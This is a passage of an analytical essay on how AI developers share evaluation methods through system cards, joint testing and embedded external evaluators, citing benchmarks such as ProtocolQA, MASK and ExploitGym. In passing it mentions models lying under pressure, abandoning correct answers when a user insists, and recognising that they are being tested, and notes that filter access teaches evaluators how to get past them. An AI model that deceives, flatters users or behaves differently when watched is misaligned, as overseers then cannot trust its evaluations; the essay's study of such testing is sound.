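ProtocolQA is the most likely example of a method that spread through a card. It began as a multiple-choice test in a set of biology benchmarks. FutureHouse, the research organisation that wrote it, chose that format because it didn't think language models could yet reliably grade most kinds of free-form answers. OpenAI later converted 108 of the questions into open-ended ones and described the change in its cards. SpaceXAI now uses an open-ended version too, although LLM Stats' *ProtocolQA* lists a multiple-choice score for its earlier model, Grok 4.1.

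SpaceXAI credits the original benchmark rather than OpenAI, so it may have had the same idea independently. But its scores suggest that it used the same questions as OpenAI. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, which match 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108. SpaceXAI doesn't state the number of questions, explain how it graded the answers or give a human score, so readers can't safely compare 87% with the 54% that OpenAI reported for the consensus of its experts. SpaceXAI also doesn't explain why the newer model scored lower, though a drop of eight correct answers out of 108 could be chance.

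TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's own replacement for ProtocolQA, is not as widely used. To build it, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. After an independent expert review, the set had 52 procedures and 156 questions. OpenAI gave the test to 12 other experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold for models.

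This description of the method is good enough for a company with access to biologists to build a similar test. SpaceXAI has not reported one. Most of the biology tests in its two cards were published by outside researchers, and a few are its own. Downloading a benchmark is much cheaper than hiring scientists to write one, so a description alone may not be enough to get other companies to adopt a method.

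The Virology Capabilities Test has spread more widely, largely through its makers' efforts. They published a paper, which SpaceXAI cites, and SecureBio also runs the test for developers. In a correction to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic acknowledged the Center for AI Safety's contribution to its virology evaluation. For the GPT-5 card, SecureBio ran its tests ten times on each model and included a competitor's model, Grok 4. On the text-only virology questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.0% and Grok 4 scored 45.8%, while on another set of difficult biology questions they scored 47.6% and 37.4%. Readers can compare these scores directly because one team tested both models. SpaceXAI's later score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 is harder to compare because the card omits the answer format.

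Developers may also change a test when they adopt it. MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. SpaceXAI uses a version in which an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, but it can only lower the number of answers counted as lies. SpaceXAI reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% for Grok 4.6 but not the rate under the original rules, so readers can't tell how much the change affected the result.

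OpenAI and Anthropic report results on some of the same tests. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and Anthropic reported a score on it for Mythos 5. In July 2026, Anthropic added ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, to its Opus 5 card alongside a similar test called ExploitBench. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported results on both for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.4% and 100%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Both companies follow the same research, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic's card.

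Automated behaviour audits are a harder case. In these, one model plays out many scenarios with the model under test and another grades what happened. Anthropic released its tool for this, Petri, as open-source code, so other developers don't have to rebuild it from a card. SpaceXAI's sections on behaviour contain only narrower tests, such as whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. A developer who runs Petri still has to choose scenarios, check the grader and decide which results would be serious enough to delay a release.

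In nearly all of these cases, the method reached other developers through a paper, a dataset, code or an outside test-maker. The cards mainly gave them scores and showed which tests rivals took seriously. The cards may have had more influence than this suggests, because companies rarely credit each other and can borrow ideas without leaving a trace. Much of the evidence also comes from one company, SpaceXAI, whose cards list the sources of their public tests and may not be typical.

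### Other ways to pass on a method

Developers have other ways to share what they know, and some of them carry more detail than a card.

| Channel | What it passes on | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Scores, outlines of methods, some failures | Anyone |
| Joint evaluation | Results of one company's private tests on another's models | Both companies, and the public through their reports |
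| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential information; published advice on good practice | Its members; anyone |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal evidence and working practices | The evaluators, and the public through their reports |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in what OpenAI called a pilot. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. This kind of testing can reveal weaknesses that a company's own tests miss, because each company designs its tests around problems it already knows about. Felstead argues that direct work between two companies also allows a hands-on exchange of expertise that an industry body can't easily provide. In this case each company ran its own tests, so the other learned the results but not necessarily how to build the tests.

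The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchanges reach only its members, but other companies can use its published advice. xAI was not among the members Felstead lists, yet its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) includes the Forum's protocols for red teaming among the practices the company refers to. xAI says it evaluates these standards every year and builds them into its tests and safeguards, but it doesn't explain which parts it adopted.

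Outside evaluators see more of a company's evidence than readers of a card do, but usually not for long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
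- With grey-box access, they can also see some of its inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine the model fully and train it further.

Giving evaluators more access to a model makes it easier to find abilities that the model doesn't show in ordinary answers, but it also increases the risk of leaks. Even word probabilities can reveal roughly how large a model is, and an evaluator who can examine the filters learns how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with the methods other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. They also want evaluators to get more information and time, because a team with white-box access and three days may achieve less than one with ordinary access and a month.

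In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with embedded assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can publish their findings, subject to some redactions. They can also ask follow-up questions, look at unflattering results and learn why staff rejected a design, which readers of a card cannot do.

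Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another, putting trade secrets at risk. The same transfer could be a benefit when the knowledge concerns safety methods. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and may notice that one has solved a problem the other still has. But confidentiality terms limit what METR can pass on, and smaller developers would benefit only from what it publishes.

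### Whether cards will get worse

Some AI safety researchers expect cards to get worse by default, partly because developers increasingly use AI to write them. This is riskiest when a model writes well enough for staff to rely on it but still makes mistakes that they are too busy to catch. Shorter gaps between releases could also lead developers to run more of their tests on early versions of a model.

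Checking would become harder as AI speeds up research. Companies will have more secrets and stronger reasons to protect them, so they may base more of their safety arguments on evidence that outsiders can't see. Outsiders would also have less time to find a flaw before it mattered.

The main worry is that developers will have more to gain from misleading people. If the true risk rises, an accurate card will be more alarming, and governments may be more willing to slow the company down. A company that believes it is close to winning a race would especially want to avoid that. It could mislead people without lying, by choosing a gentler summary or leaving out a test.

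Other trends, however, could make cards more informative and easier to check. AI can repeat experiments, test alternative explanations and read far more transcripts than a human team could. Companies may put more effort into cards as the stakes rise, and governments, rivals and independent researchers will have more reason to examine them. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's September 2026 card described fewer of the model's mistakes than its June card, but it openly described the faulty training tasks.

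Outside reviewers can help by checking whether a developer's conclusion follows from its premises and looking for other explanations, such as the model recognising that it was being tested. They can also send each section of a card to the people who made the test it uses, who are likely to spot misuse quickly. When a developer relies on private evidence, reviewers can press it to show that evidence to a trusted third party, and treat the claim with caution if it won't.

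However, criticism can also discourage disclosure. If a company gets more hostility for a poor card than a rival gets for publishing nothing, both learn that silence is safer. Critics can reduce this risk by asking about the rival in the same review. For example, if one developer admits to an error in training, critics can point out that its competitors haven't said whether they made the same error, and ask them to.

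California's SB 53 requires developers of new frontier models to publish something, but they can still leave critics almost no material to work with by publishing a short card instead of a detailed one.
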